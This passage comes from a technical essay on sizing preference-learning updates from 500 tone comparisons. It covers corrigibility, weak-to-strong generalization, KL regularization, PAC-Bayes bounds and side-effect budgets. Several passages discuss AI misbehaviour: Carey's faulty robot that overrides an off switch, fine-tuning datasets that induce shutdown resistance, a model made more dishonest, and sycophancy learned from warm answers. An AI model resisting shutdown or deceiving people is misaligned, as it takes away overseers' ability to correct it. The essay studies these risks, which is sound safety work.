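They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one makes sense under some set of weights. If too many don't, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In their simulations, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen long-run results when none were. The developer with 500 comparisons could similarly check whether the reward model can fit a batch of careful verdicts before using it to overrule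 any.

### A prior that excludes the truth

Such checks fail if the error is in a part of the system that the check relies on. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good one every time, concludes that it predicts the person perfectly, and then performs the bad one.

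Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so anything it learns about θ from orders doesn't change what it does. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

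Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that switching off is a mistake. If the robot can't bypass the switch, forcing it to obey raises the average to 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the prior and the reward function are wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this value-learning type does follow shutdown requests under certain conditions. These include two demanding ones: the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot has all of the person's observations.

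A prior can exclude the truth in practice without giving it a probability of zero. Suppose the developer considers two hypotheses about terminal diagnoses: either 60% of people want a gentle introduction first, or 60% want the prognosis first. The second is true. Each verdict for the prognosis multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each verdict against divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore rise on average by

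(0.6 − 0.4) × ln 1.5 = 0.081

per independent verdict. If the truth started at 1 in 1,000, it takes about 85 verdicts to bring it level with the alternative. From 1 in 10,000 it takes 114, and from 1 in a million, 170. If the truth started at zero, no number is enough, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

These numbers are harder to reach when the verdicts come from the same few people. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, ten raters can never supply the equivalent of more than 100 independent verdicts, however many questions they answer. A hundred independent verdicts multiply the odds by about 3,300, so a true hypothesis that started at 1 in 10,000 would still be the less likely one after a million verdicts from those ten raters. But 200 verdicts from 50 people, worth about 154 independent ones, would be enough to overturn the prior.

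Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with responses that the model almost never gives. If the right kind of answer has a probability of 1 in a million, a run that samples 100 responses to each of 500 prompts has only a 5% chance of producing it even once, and the reward model can't reward an answer that never appears. DPO avoids this problem because the dataset supplies the responses.

### Strong students and weak teachers

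Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the disagreement into an experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. The small model stood in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

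(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, which is the relevant comparison for the tone case, stronger models recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

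Burns and colleagues then let the student trust itself. Their confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, leaving a weight of 0.25 on the teacher's label. If the teacher gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student predicts that it is true, the final target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, whose own predictions were less reliable.

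Early stopping also helped, at least in principle. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on preference data and 15 more on language tasks. But finding that moment required the correct labels, and stopping according to the teacher's labels instead recovered 10 points less on the language tasks.

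Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, even though training pushed them to copy everything. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theoretical work in which the student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's errors. But Burns and colleagues point out that future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they could copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

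### What later experiments found

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with reward models and tested the students on preference datasets they hadn't trained on. The table shows by how many percentage points an 8-billion-parameter Llama student beat its 1-billion-parameter teacher after training on one dataset, HelpSteer3.

| Restraint on the student | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
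|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Lower adapter rank | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the old weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Penalty on changes to internal representations | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restraint improved the results on both unfamiliar datasets, and most also helped on the original one. The penalty on distance from the old weights is a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained model, so its success is fairly direct evidence for using a stronger prior when the labels are flawed. But making the penalty on representations ten or a hundred times as strong gave worse results on every dataset. A Qwen student with the same penalty still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on one unfamiliar dataset. A similar penalty did not help against emergent misalignment in Kaczér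 and colleagues' experiments, so the success here may not carry over to other problems.

Other researchers decide whether to trust each label individually. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) checks whether the strong model can already answer a question before relying on the weak label, and *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to pick out the labels worth training on. Selecting labels is better suited than a strong prior to a dataset in which most labels are fine and a few are badly wrong, because a strong prior weakens the good labels as well as the bad ones.

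Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a team of Claude agents search for better methods. On chat preferences, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. Another of the agents' methods recovered 78% by applying, on a larger scale, the Bayesian calculation from the start of this section. It takes the untrained strong model's preference on each pair as the prior, estimates how reliable the teacher is on that kind of pair, and combines the two. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the method relies on the prior.

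When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences on those comparisons were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting its preferences would help, since they had allowed it only a one-token choice between A and B. The success with small models doesn't yet show that a developer can extract a useful prior from a large one.

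All these experiments assume a correct answer that exists apart from the labels. For tone, there may not be one. If most patients like warmth, then warmth is right for most patients, and a student that disagrees with representative raters about tone is only substituting its own taste for theirs.

### Taste, facts and safety limits

An obvious compromise is a weak prior for matters of taste, where the labels define the right answer, and a strong one for facts, where the model is often more accurate than the labels. Safety limits would get the strongest prior, so that a few hundred careless or malicious labels couldn't remove them.

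The evidence only partly supports this compromise. Students recovered far more of the gap on tasks with definite answers than on preferences, and the poems about the sun show that a model can't guess a private taste. But the assistant that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained on the model's own labels did better on chat and safety than the one trained on human labels, and worse on mathematics and code, which is the opposite of what the compromise predicts. They suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code. The right strength seems to depend on who the raters are as much as on the subject, so a pharmacist's verdict on the drug warning should count for more than a passer-by's.

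Different strengths could still help with lessons that the data can't separate. Suppose the warmer answer in every tone pair also agrees more with the patient's beliefs, by the same amount. A reward model gives each quality its own weight. With equal Gaussian priors on the two weights, training divides the credit equally, and the model learns to flatter as much as to be kind. If the prior on warmth has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior on agreement has one of 0.1, the credit divides in proportion to the variances, 100 to 1, so warmth gets 99% of it. The developer has chosen between the two explanations in advance, which is useful if the choice is right. If raters were really rewarding agreement, these pairs could not reveal the mistake.

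A language model has no separate weight for agreement, and a single preference label often mixes taste, fact and safety. Setting the KL coefficient separately for each pair can keep the model closer to its original behavior on a drug warning than on a choice of greeting, but both pairs still update the same parameters.

For safety limits, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for lexicographic utilities. The system compares two answers on safety first and considers warmth only if they tie, so no amount of warmth makes up for a missing warning. This fully protects the limit from labels about tone, but it also recreates Carey's problem. If the limit is wrong (say, the assistant refuses to discuss ordinary painkiller doses), no number of tone comparisons will correct it. Changing the limit requires a separate process, such as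 a review by people with the authority to rewrite the rule.

Somebody also has to decide which matters count as taste, which as fact and which as safety. Whether to tell a dying patient the prognosis unasked could be any of the three. Developers currently make this decision, often without noticing, because they usually apply one learning rate and one KL coefficient to everything. Letting the model sort the comparisons takes less work, and He and colleagues already use language models to set a coefficient for each pair. But a model with a mistaken belief would tend to classify comparisons about it as factual, which would shield the belief from correction. It seems better to let patients decide the tone and clinicians the medical content, with a named person responsible for the safety limits. Even then, the developer has to translate their decisions into numbers. *The AI off-switch problem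 as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers can use what they know about people's preferences to build priors that favour deferring to those people.

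## Choosing the size of an update

Once people have decided what the 500 tone comparisons may change, the developer still has to pick a KL coefficient, a learning rate and a stopping point. Statistics and learning theory offer several rules for this, based on different assumptions. With so little data, those assumptions matter as much as the settings they produce.

### Testing on comparisons the model hasn't seen

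The most familiar method is to keep some comparisons out of training, train a model at each of several settings, and choose the setting whose model best predicts the held-out verdicts. Those verdicts must be typical of the ones that matter, but the method requires no prior or theory of how the model learns.

This way of choosing the size of an update barely works with a small dataset. With 100 held-out pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points, and narrowing that to ±2 points would take 2,400 pairs. If the 100 verdicts came from two raters and had the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, they would be equivalent to only 17 independent verdicts, and the interval would be ±24 points.

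Comparing two models on the same pairs removes some of the noise. If they disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, one model has to be right on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. But models trained with two values of β may rank every pair the same way and differ only in how far apart they put the answers. Predictive loss can distinguish such models even though their accuracy is identical. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's verdict.

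The DPO loss can measure how well a policy predicts held-out preferences, but its values aren't comparable across β. Suppose training has shifted the log-probability gap by 5 toward the chosen response on half the held-out pairs and by 5 toward the rejected response on the other half. The average loss is 0.724 at β = 0.1 and 0.693 at β = 0.01, so the same policy looks better at the lower β. Kruzhilov therefore scores held-out pairs with β fixed at 1, whatever value training used. This makes the runs comparable, but a few pairs with very large shifts toward the rejected response can dominate the average.

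Cross-validation makes better use of 500 pairs. The developer splits them into five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and pools the results. Every verdict is then used for testing, and the margin of error for a result near 50% shrinks to a little over ±4 points if the verdicts are independent. All of a rater's verdicts should go in the same part, because otherwise the model can learn that person's taste in training and score higher when tested on the same person.

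Trying many settings also widens the margin of error. For one setting chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that accuracy measured on 100 independent pairs is within 14 points of the true accuracy. For the guarantee to cover 24 settings at once, the margin grows to 19 points. A common safeguard is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the setting that moves the model least among those whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. On a small dataset this usually means a small update, because so many settings fall within that range.

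Held-out pairs share the flaws of the training pairs. If the warm answers flatter patients throughout the dataset, a model that has learned to flatter will predict the held-out preferences very well. Testing on held-out pairs can also fail to reveal damage to the text a model writes. *Less is More* (2025) describes DPO runs on 6,000 selected pairs with β = 0.01 and two passes through the data. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. In one of these runs, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The gap between them grew from 200 to 3,200 nats, so anyone who checked only the ranking would think the model had learned very well.

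### Discounting the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the right update only if the model of the data is right. A Bradley-Terry model with independent verdicts is at best roughly right, so the posterior will often be too confident. A tempered posterior corrects for this by raising the likelihood to a power κ:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^κ

*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) explains that κ = 1 gives the standard posterior and κ = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Statisticians call κ the learning rate, but it isn't the step size of gradient descent. With a beta prior, κ multiplies the counts. If ten raters supplied 50 tone verdicts each, the design effect is 5.9, and dividing the counts by it is the same as setting κ = 0.17. The 500 verdicts then count as 85, and a prior centred on 50% and equivalent to 20 verdicts lowers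 the estimate from 70% to 66%.

There the correlation between raters determines κ. When nobody knows what is wrong with the model, the developer has to estimate κ from the data, and Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared four ways to do it:

- Grünwald's SafeBayes goes through the data in order and predicts each observation from the ones before it. It chooses the κ between 0 and 1 with the lowest total loss, averaged over the posterior.
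- Holmes and Walker compare how far the data move the prior with how far they would move it if the model were right. If the actual data carry four times the expected information, κ is √(1/4), or 0.5.
- Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. With one unknown quantity, κ is the curvature of the loss divided by the variance of its slope across observations.
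- Syring and Martin resample the dataset many times and adjust κ until the 95% interval contains the original estimate in 95% of the resampled datasets.

Wu and Martin began with a case where the ideal κ is known. If the true noise has twice the standard deviation the model assumes, the ideal κ is 1/4. All four methods did well when the error in the model was mild. As the error grew, the intervals from SafeBayes and from Holmes and Walker's method became too narrow, while the other two methods stayed close to 95% coverage. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on the inputs, only Syring and Martin's method still reached 95%.

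Of Wu and Martin's examples, the logistic regression is closest to preference data, since the Bradley-Terry model is also logistic. It was used to estimate the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice. When the assumed curve was badly wrong, all four methods for setting κ gave intervals that missed the true value far too often. Replacing the likelihood with a loss that directly measured the quantity of interest, then setting κ by Syring and Martin's method, restored the 95% coverage. Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that this method works in general.

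A developer could also misapply these methods by treating each verdict, rather than each rater, as one observation. In the tone data, this makes the curvature and the variance of the slope both 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so Lyddon and colleagues' formula gives κ = 1 however similar each rater's verdicts are to one another. Treating each rater as one observation gives a κ of about 0.17, though any estimate from only ten raters is very rough.

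Power priors apply the same technique to older data. Suppose an earlier project collected 2,000 comparisons on the tone of legal answers, and 60% favoured the warmer one. Raising their likelihood to the power 0.05 gives a prior equivalent to 100 verdicts. Adding the 500 medical verdicts at full weight gives an estimate of 68%. The 0.05 is hard to choose because one old dataset provides only one example of how well legal preferences predict medical ones.

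Tempering DPO by multiplying its loss by 0.17 has almost no effect, because the loss keeps the same minimum and Adam rescales its steps. To discount the evidence, the developer has to change the balance between the data and an explicit prior. In supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples with a KL penalty from the reference model to the policy, a prior worth 20 examples needs a penalty weight of 20/500, or 0.04. If the 500 examples are worth only 85, the weight should be 20/85, or 0.24.

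### Caution in proportion to uncertainty

Tempering treats every preference judgment alike, even though a dataset contains much more evidence about some responses than others. Pessimistic methods replace each estimated reward with a lower confidence bound, so responses with little evidence behind their estimates receive less probability.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analysed a simple version. For each prompt and response, take the average observed reward and subtract a penalty:

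b = √(4 × ln(2SA/δ) / N)

S is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses to each, N is the number of times the response appears in the data, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The policy follows the usual formula, multiplying each reference probability by exp((average reward − b)/β). With one prompt, two responses and δ = 0.05, the penalty b is 1.32 after 10 observations of a response and 0.13 after 1,000.

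This version assumes numerical rewards instead of comparisons. If a dataset compares the same two answers every time, both have the same N, so the penalties cancel and the policy is no more cautious than before. The natural adaptation is to put the confidence bound on the reward difference and leave the policy unchanged if the interval includes zero. For 350 wins in 500 independent verdicts, the estimated difference is 0.85 and the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.66, which corresponds to a preference of 66%. If the 500 verdicts carry only as much information as 85 independent ones, the lower end corresponds to 59%. For the terminal diagnoses, with seven wins in ten, the interval includes zero, so the policy stays at the reference.

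Ji and colleagues proved how quickly the policy's shortfall, measured on the KL-penalised objective, shrinks with n observations. It also depends on coverage, C, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above the reference. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is

SAC / (β × n) when β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when it is below

They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. With one prompt, two evenly split responses and C = 2, the threshold for 500 observations is about 0.09. Collecting ten times as much data reduces the shortfall by a factor of ten at β = 0.1, but only by a factor of about 3.2 at β = 0.01. If the 500 medical questions had nothing in common, the threshold would be 2 and the guaranteed shortfall would be larger than the whole range of rewards. Both figures therefore depend on how much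 the questions share, which the theorem doesn't address.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) extends the analysis to tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, such as those an AI agent performs. The amount of data needed grows with the cube of the effective number of steps, so doubling the steps requires eight times as much data. The matching upper bound holds only when β is at least 1.4 times the number of steps. Liu also found that when β is low and many actions are rare in the data, estimates without a penalty can fail, while pessimistic ones don't.

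A low β makes coverage much harder to achieve. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, C can be as large as exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. It also proves that coverage of the best policy is both necessary and sufficient for learning efficiently from fixed data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a developer can skip the pessimism and use the estimated rewards directly. According to Ji and colleagues, the guarantee then worsens by the same factor, exp(1/β), which is tolerable at β = 1 but far too large at β = 0.1.

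### A coefficient that shrinks with the data

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) derived a rule for comparison data that links β to the size of the dataset. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing ln x with x + ln x, where x is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. This adds the χ² penalty described earlier, which weighs much more heavily on rare responses. χPO also limits how large the reward gap can become, so unanimous verdicts can't push it to infinity.

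Their bound on the shortfall in true reward, compared with any policy whose coverage is C, has three parts:

s × √C + β × C + s²/β

The quantity s measures the error in the fitted rewards and is proportional to 1/√n. Coverage here is the average of x over the policy's own responses. In the bound, β × C is the loss from holding back, and s²/β is the loss from exploiting errors in the reward. The best β is s/√C. A developer who doesn't know C can use β = s, which still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With s = 0.1 and C = 4, the best β is 0.05 and gives a bound of 0.6, while β = s = 0.1 gives 0.7.

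Suppose β = 0.1 suits a dataset of 60,000 pairs, such as UltraFeedback. The square-root rule then gives 0.1 × √120, or about 1.1, for 500 pairs. This is only a rough guide, because the starting value comes from DPO and the calculation assumes that everything except n stays the same. The formula for s includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the number of policies the model could represent, which nobody can count for a language model. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data, because the best β depends on the true rewards and on C. Still, the rule clearly implies a higher coefficient for a smaller dataset, while most developers use the same one for both.

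They also built an example in which KL is the wrong kind of restraint. It has four possible responses. A safe one has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare ones have reference probabilities of 1/(2n) each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The data probably contain neither, so the fitted model may swap their rewards. The fourth response is common and worthless. With n = 500, β = 0.05 and an unlucky fit, DPO would give the worthless rare response 98% of the time, while χPO would give it about 1% of the time and the safe response 99%. Raising β helps DPO until the common worthless response becomes too likely. At the best setting, about 0.16, DPO gives the safe response 92% of the time, but in a more elaborate example in the paper, no value of β works. Adding imitation of good answers to the DPO loss, a popular remedy, also fails.

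The guarantee for χPO depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has a single score. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for general preferences, which may be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the error on new data without holding any data out. The developer chooses a prior distribution over the model's parameters before seeing the data. Training produces another distribution, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior's average error on new examples exceeds its average training error by at most

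√((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

This bound holds for every posterior at once, so the developer can compare as many updates as they like and choose the one with the lowest total. For a KL of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.16 with 500 comparisons and 0.05 with 5,000. The table compares three invented updates, where error is the share of verdicts predicted wrongly.

| Training error | KL | Bound on error, 500 pairs | Bound on error, 5,000 pairs |
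|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5 nats | 45.9% | 38.6% |
| 30% | 20 nats | 46.4% | 35.3% |
| 25% | 100 nats | 57.7% | 35.4% |

The smallest update has the best guarantee with 500 pairs, and the middle one does with 5,000. If 30% of raters prefer the brisk answer, an error of 25% means the model has begun to memorise individual verdicts, and the bound penalises this memorisation heavily on the smaller dataset.

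This KL is a divergence between distributions over parameters, so a developer can't use the policy's KL from a training log. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same standard deviation in every direction, the KL is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The rank-1 adapter mentioned earlier has about 3 million weights. If each moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL is 15,000 nats and the extra term for 500 pairs is 3.9, which makes the bound useless because the error can't exceed 1. A larger standard deviation would reduce the KL, but the guarantee covers models drawn at random from the posterior, so the model would have to keep working with more noise in its weights.

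The theorem also assumes that the comparisons are independent. With ten raters, the 500 comparisons are equivalent to only 85 independent ones, which raises the extra term in the bound for a 20-nat update from 0.16 to 0.39. The bound covers only error on comparisons like those in the dataset, so a model could meet it and still get much worse at other tasks, such as working with spreadsheets.

### A budget for side effects

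None of these rules limits off-target change, so the developer has to measure it separately. To set a behavioural budget, the developer chooses a fixed set of unrelated prompts before training and a limit on how much worse the model's answers to them may get. Lambert describes a similar budget based on KL divergence, but KL divergence also increases when the wording changes harmlessly.

The main advantage of a behavioural budget is that it doesn't depend on scarce human judgements. Medical exam questions, for example, have known answers, so the developer can test thousands of them at every checkpoint. Suppose training changes whether the model is right on 15% of questions, in either direction. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.2 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found that medical errors rose by 8.6 points after training for warmth. That would be about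 seven standard errors, so this test would easily detect it.

Checking that an update stays within a tight error limit takes more questions than detecting a large rise in error. If the developer will accept at most 2 percentage points of extra error and wants 95% confidence, 1,000 questions are enough only if the measured error doesn't rise at all. With 4,000 questions, the developer can accept a measured rise of up to 1 point. Detecting changes in rare behaviour also takes larger tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4%, the developer needs about 1,100 answers from each model.

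One rule is to end training when side effects grow faster than the held-out gain. Suppose one stretch of training raises agreement with held-out raters by 6 points and medical errors by 0.3 points, and the next raises agreement by 1 point and errors by 2.5. Under this rule, the developer should keep the checkpoint between the two. But a 1-point gain on 100 held-out pairs could easily be noise, so the rule compares a precise measurement of side effects with a very uncertain estimate of the gain. A hard limit on side effects is easier to apply, though the developer has to decide in advance how many more medical errors to accept for a warmer tone.

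The budget should also cover internal features, because they can change before any answer does, as Wang and colleagues' toxic-persona feature did with only 5% bad data. Such a change isn't harmful in itself, so it should prompt more testing rather than end the run automatically. The budget still misses anything nobody thought to measure. Reusing the same prompts to choose among many checkpoints also makes the chosen one look safer than it is, so the developer should keep some prompts for a final test.

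### Predicting side effects from the data

Forecasts can help the developer decide what to measure. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test because it used DPO on real preference data. The researchers assembled 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on each value separately. They measured changes in 66 values using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. They also repeated the training with supervised fine-tuning.

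To forecast the changes, they calculated how similar the values were to each other before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between forecast and result. The best methods based on the model's activations reached 0.45. One of these uses persona vectors, which researchers calculate in much the same way as the "evil" direction in preventive steering. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, and no symmetric measure of similarity could have scored above 0.89. Forecasts from the model's activations are therefore useful to a developer but unreliable.

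Developers can also use persona vectors to screen individual examples. Lambert describes a measure called projection difference, which compares how strongly a training response and the model's own response project onto a persona vector. A developer with preference data could compare the preferred and rejected answers instead. If the warmer answers in the tone dataset consistently project further onto the sycophancy vector, training on the pairs would reinforce both warmth and sycophancy, and the developer can rewrite them first.

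*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting unintended behaviour before training, using 10% to 27% of the GPU time that training took in its tests. In one test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, keyword and semantic searches of the data found no risk. The method predicted that the unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, and after training it appeared 63.4% of the time. Because the method detected the risk but greatly underestimated how often the behaviour would appear, such a forecast shouldn't determine how large an update to allow.

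Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, show that people can learn little about a dataset's side effects by reading it. They searched automatically for supervised fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change behaviour elsewhere, and found 6,575, each with about 150 examples. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. When machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose a side effect from eight options, they were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets had several side effects.

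GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, but always answering "resisting shutdown" would have scored 67%, and most of the model's correct answers other than the intended side effect were "resisting shutdown". It still named the intended side effect 57% of the time, much more often than the researchers (21%) or chance (12.5%).

Ye and colleagues selected these datasets for their side effects, so the collection doesn't show how often ordinary datasets have them. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. The researchers also cite an unintended case, in which data for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered only after the model's release.

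Training on 500 comparisons takes so little computing time that a forecast saves little of it. The forecast is mainly useful for suggesting tests the developer wouldn't have thought of.

### The 500 tone comparisons

In this example, ten raters judged 50 medical questions each, with the same correlation of 0.1, and the reference model gives warm and brisk answers equally often. The ten verdicts on terminal diagnoses came from ten different raters, so they need no correction. The table shows how often the assistant would answer warmly after perfect training, for each way of estimating the reward.

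| Estimate of the reward | All questions, β = 1 | All questions, β = 0.1 | Terminal diagnoses, β = 1 | Terminal diagnoses, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 70% | 99.98% | 70% | 99.98% |
| Tempered, with a prior worth 20 verdicts | 66% | 99.9% | 57% | 94% |
| Lower confidence bound | 59% | 98% | 50% | 50% |

β matters far more than the estimation method across the whole dataset, but on the ten questions about terminal diagnoses, only the lower confidence bound leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged. DPO can't apply a separate bound to those questions. The closest substitute is to leave them out of training and include similar questions in the behavioural budget, in case the assistant becomes warmer on those too.

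The methods all support a modest update from this dataset and show that adding raters would help more than adding questions. If 50 people had made ten comparisons each, the total would still be 500 verdicts, but they would be as informative as 263 independent ones, and the lower confidence bound would rise from 59% to 64%.

Held-out predictive loss and win rate against the reference model favor different policies. Held-out loss is lowest for a policy that gives warm answers 70% of the time. Win rate, measured by asking new raters to compare the policy's answers with the reference model's, is highest for a policy that is always warm, at 60%. A policy that is warm 66% of the time wins about 53% of comparisons. Reliably telling those two win rates apart would take roughly 800 new comparisons for each policy, more than the whole dataset. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle which policy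 to choose, because the always-warm policy gets its higher win rate while never giving brisk answers to the 30% of raters who prefer them.

A sensible procedure starts with the side effects, since the developer can measure those best. Before training, the developer checks the preference pairs against a sycophancy vector and rewrites those in which the warmer answer also agrees more with the patient. The tests for side effects might include 4,000 medical exam questions, prompts in which a patient states a false belief, requests that the assistant should refuse, and ordinary office tasks. A language model can read the training data and suggest more tests.

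The developer then trains with a few coefficients between 0.3 and 1 and saves frequent checkpoints. With plain gradient descent, a higher β also makes the first steps larger, so the developer should lower the learning rate in proportion. Each setting takes five runs for cross-validation, keeping each rater's pairs in the same fold, and one run on all 500 pairs. The developer rejects any checkpoint that exceeds the budget, however well it predicts the raters' verdicts. Among the rest, the developer applies the one-standard-error rule and picks the most restrained setting whose score on the held-out verdicts is within one standard error of the best. The developer should also read a sample of the new answers, because ranking pairs and testing with exam questions would not reveal occasional gibberish.

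If every checkpoint that makes the assistant noticeably warmer also exceeds the budget, a different β is unlikely to help. The developer then needs different data, such as pairs in which the warmer answer contradicts the patient and the brisk one agrees.
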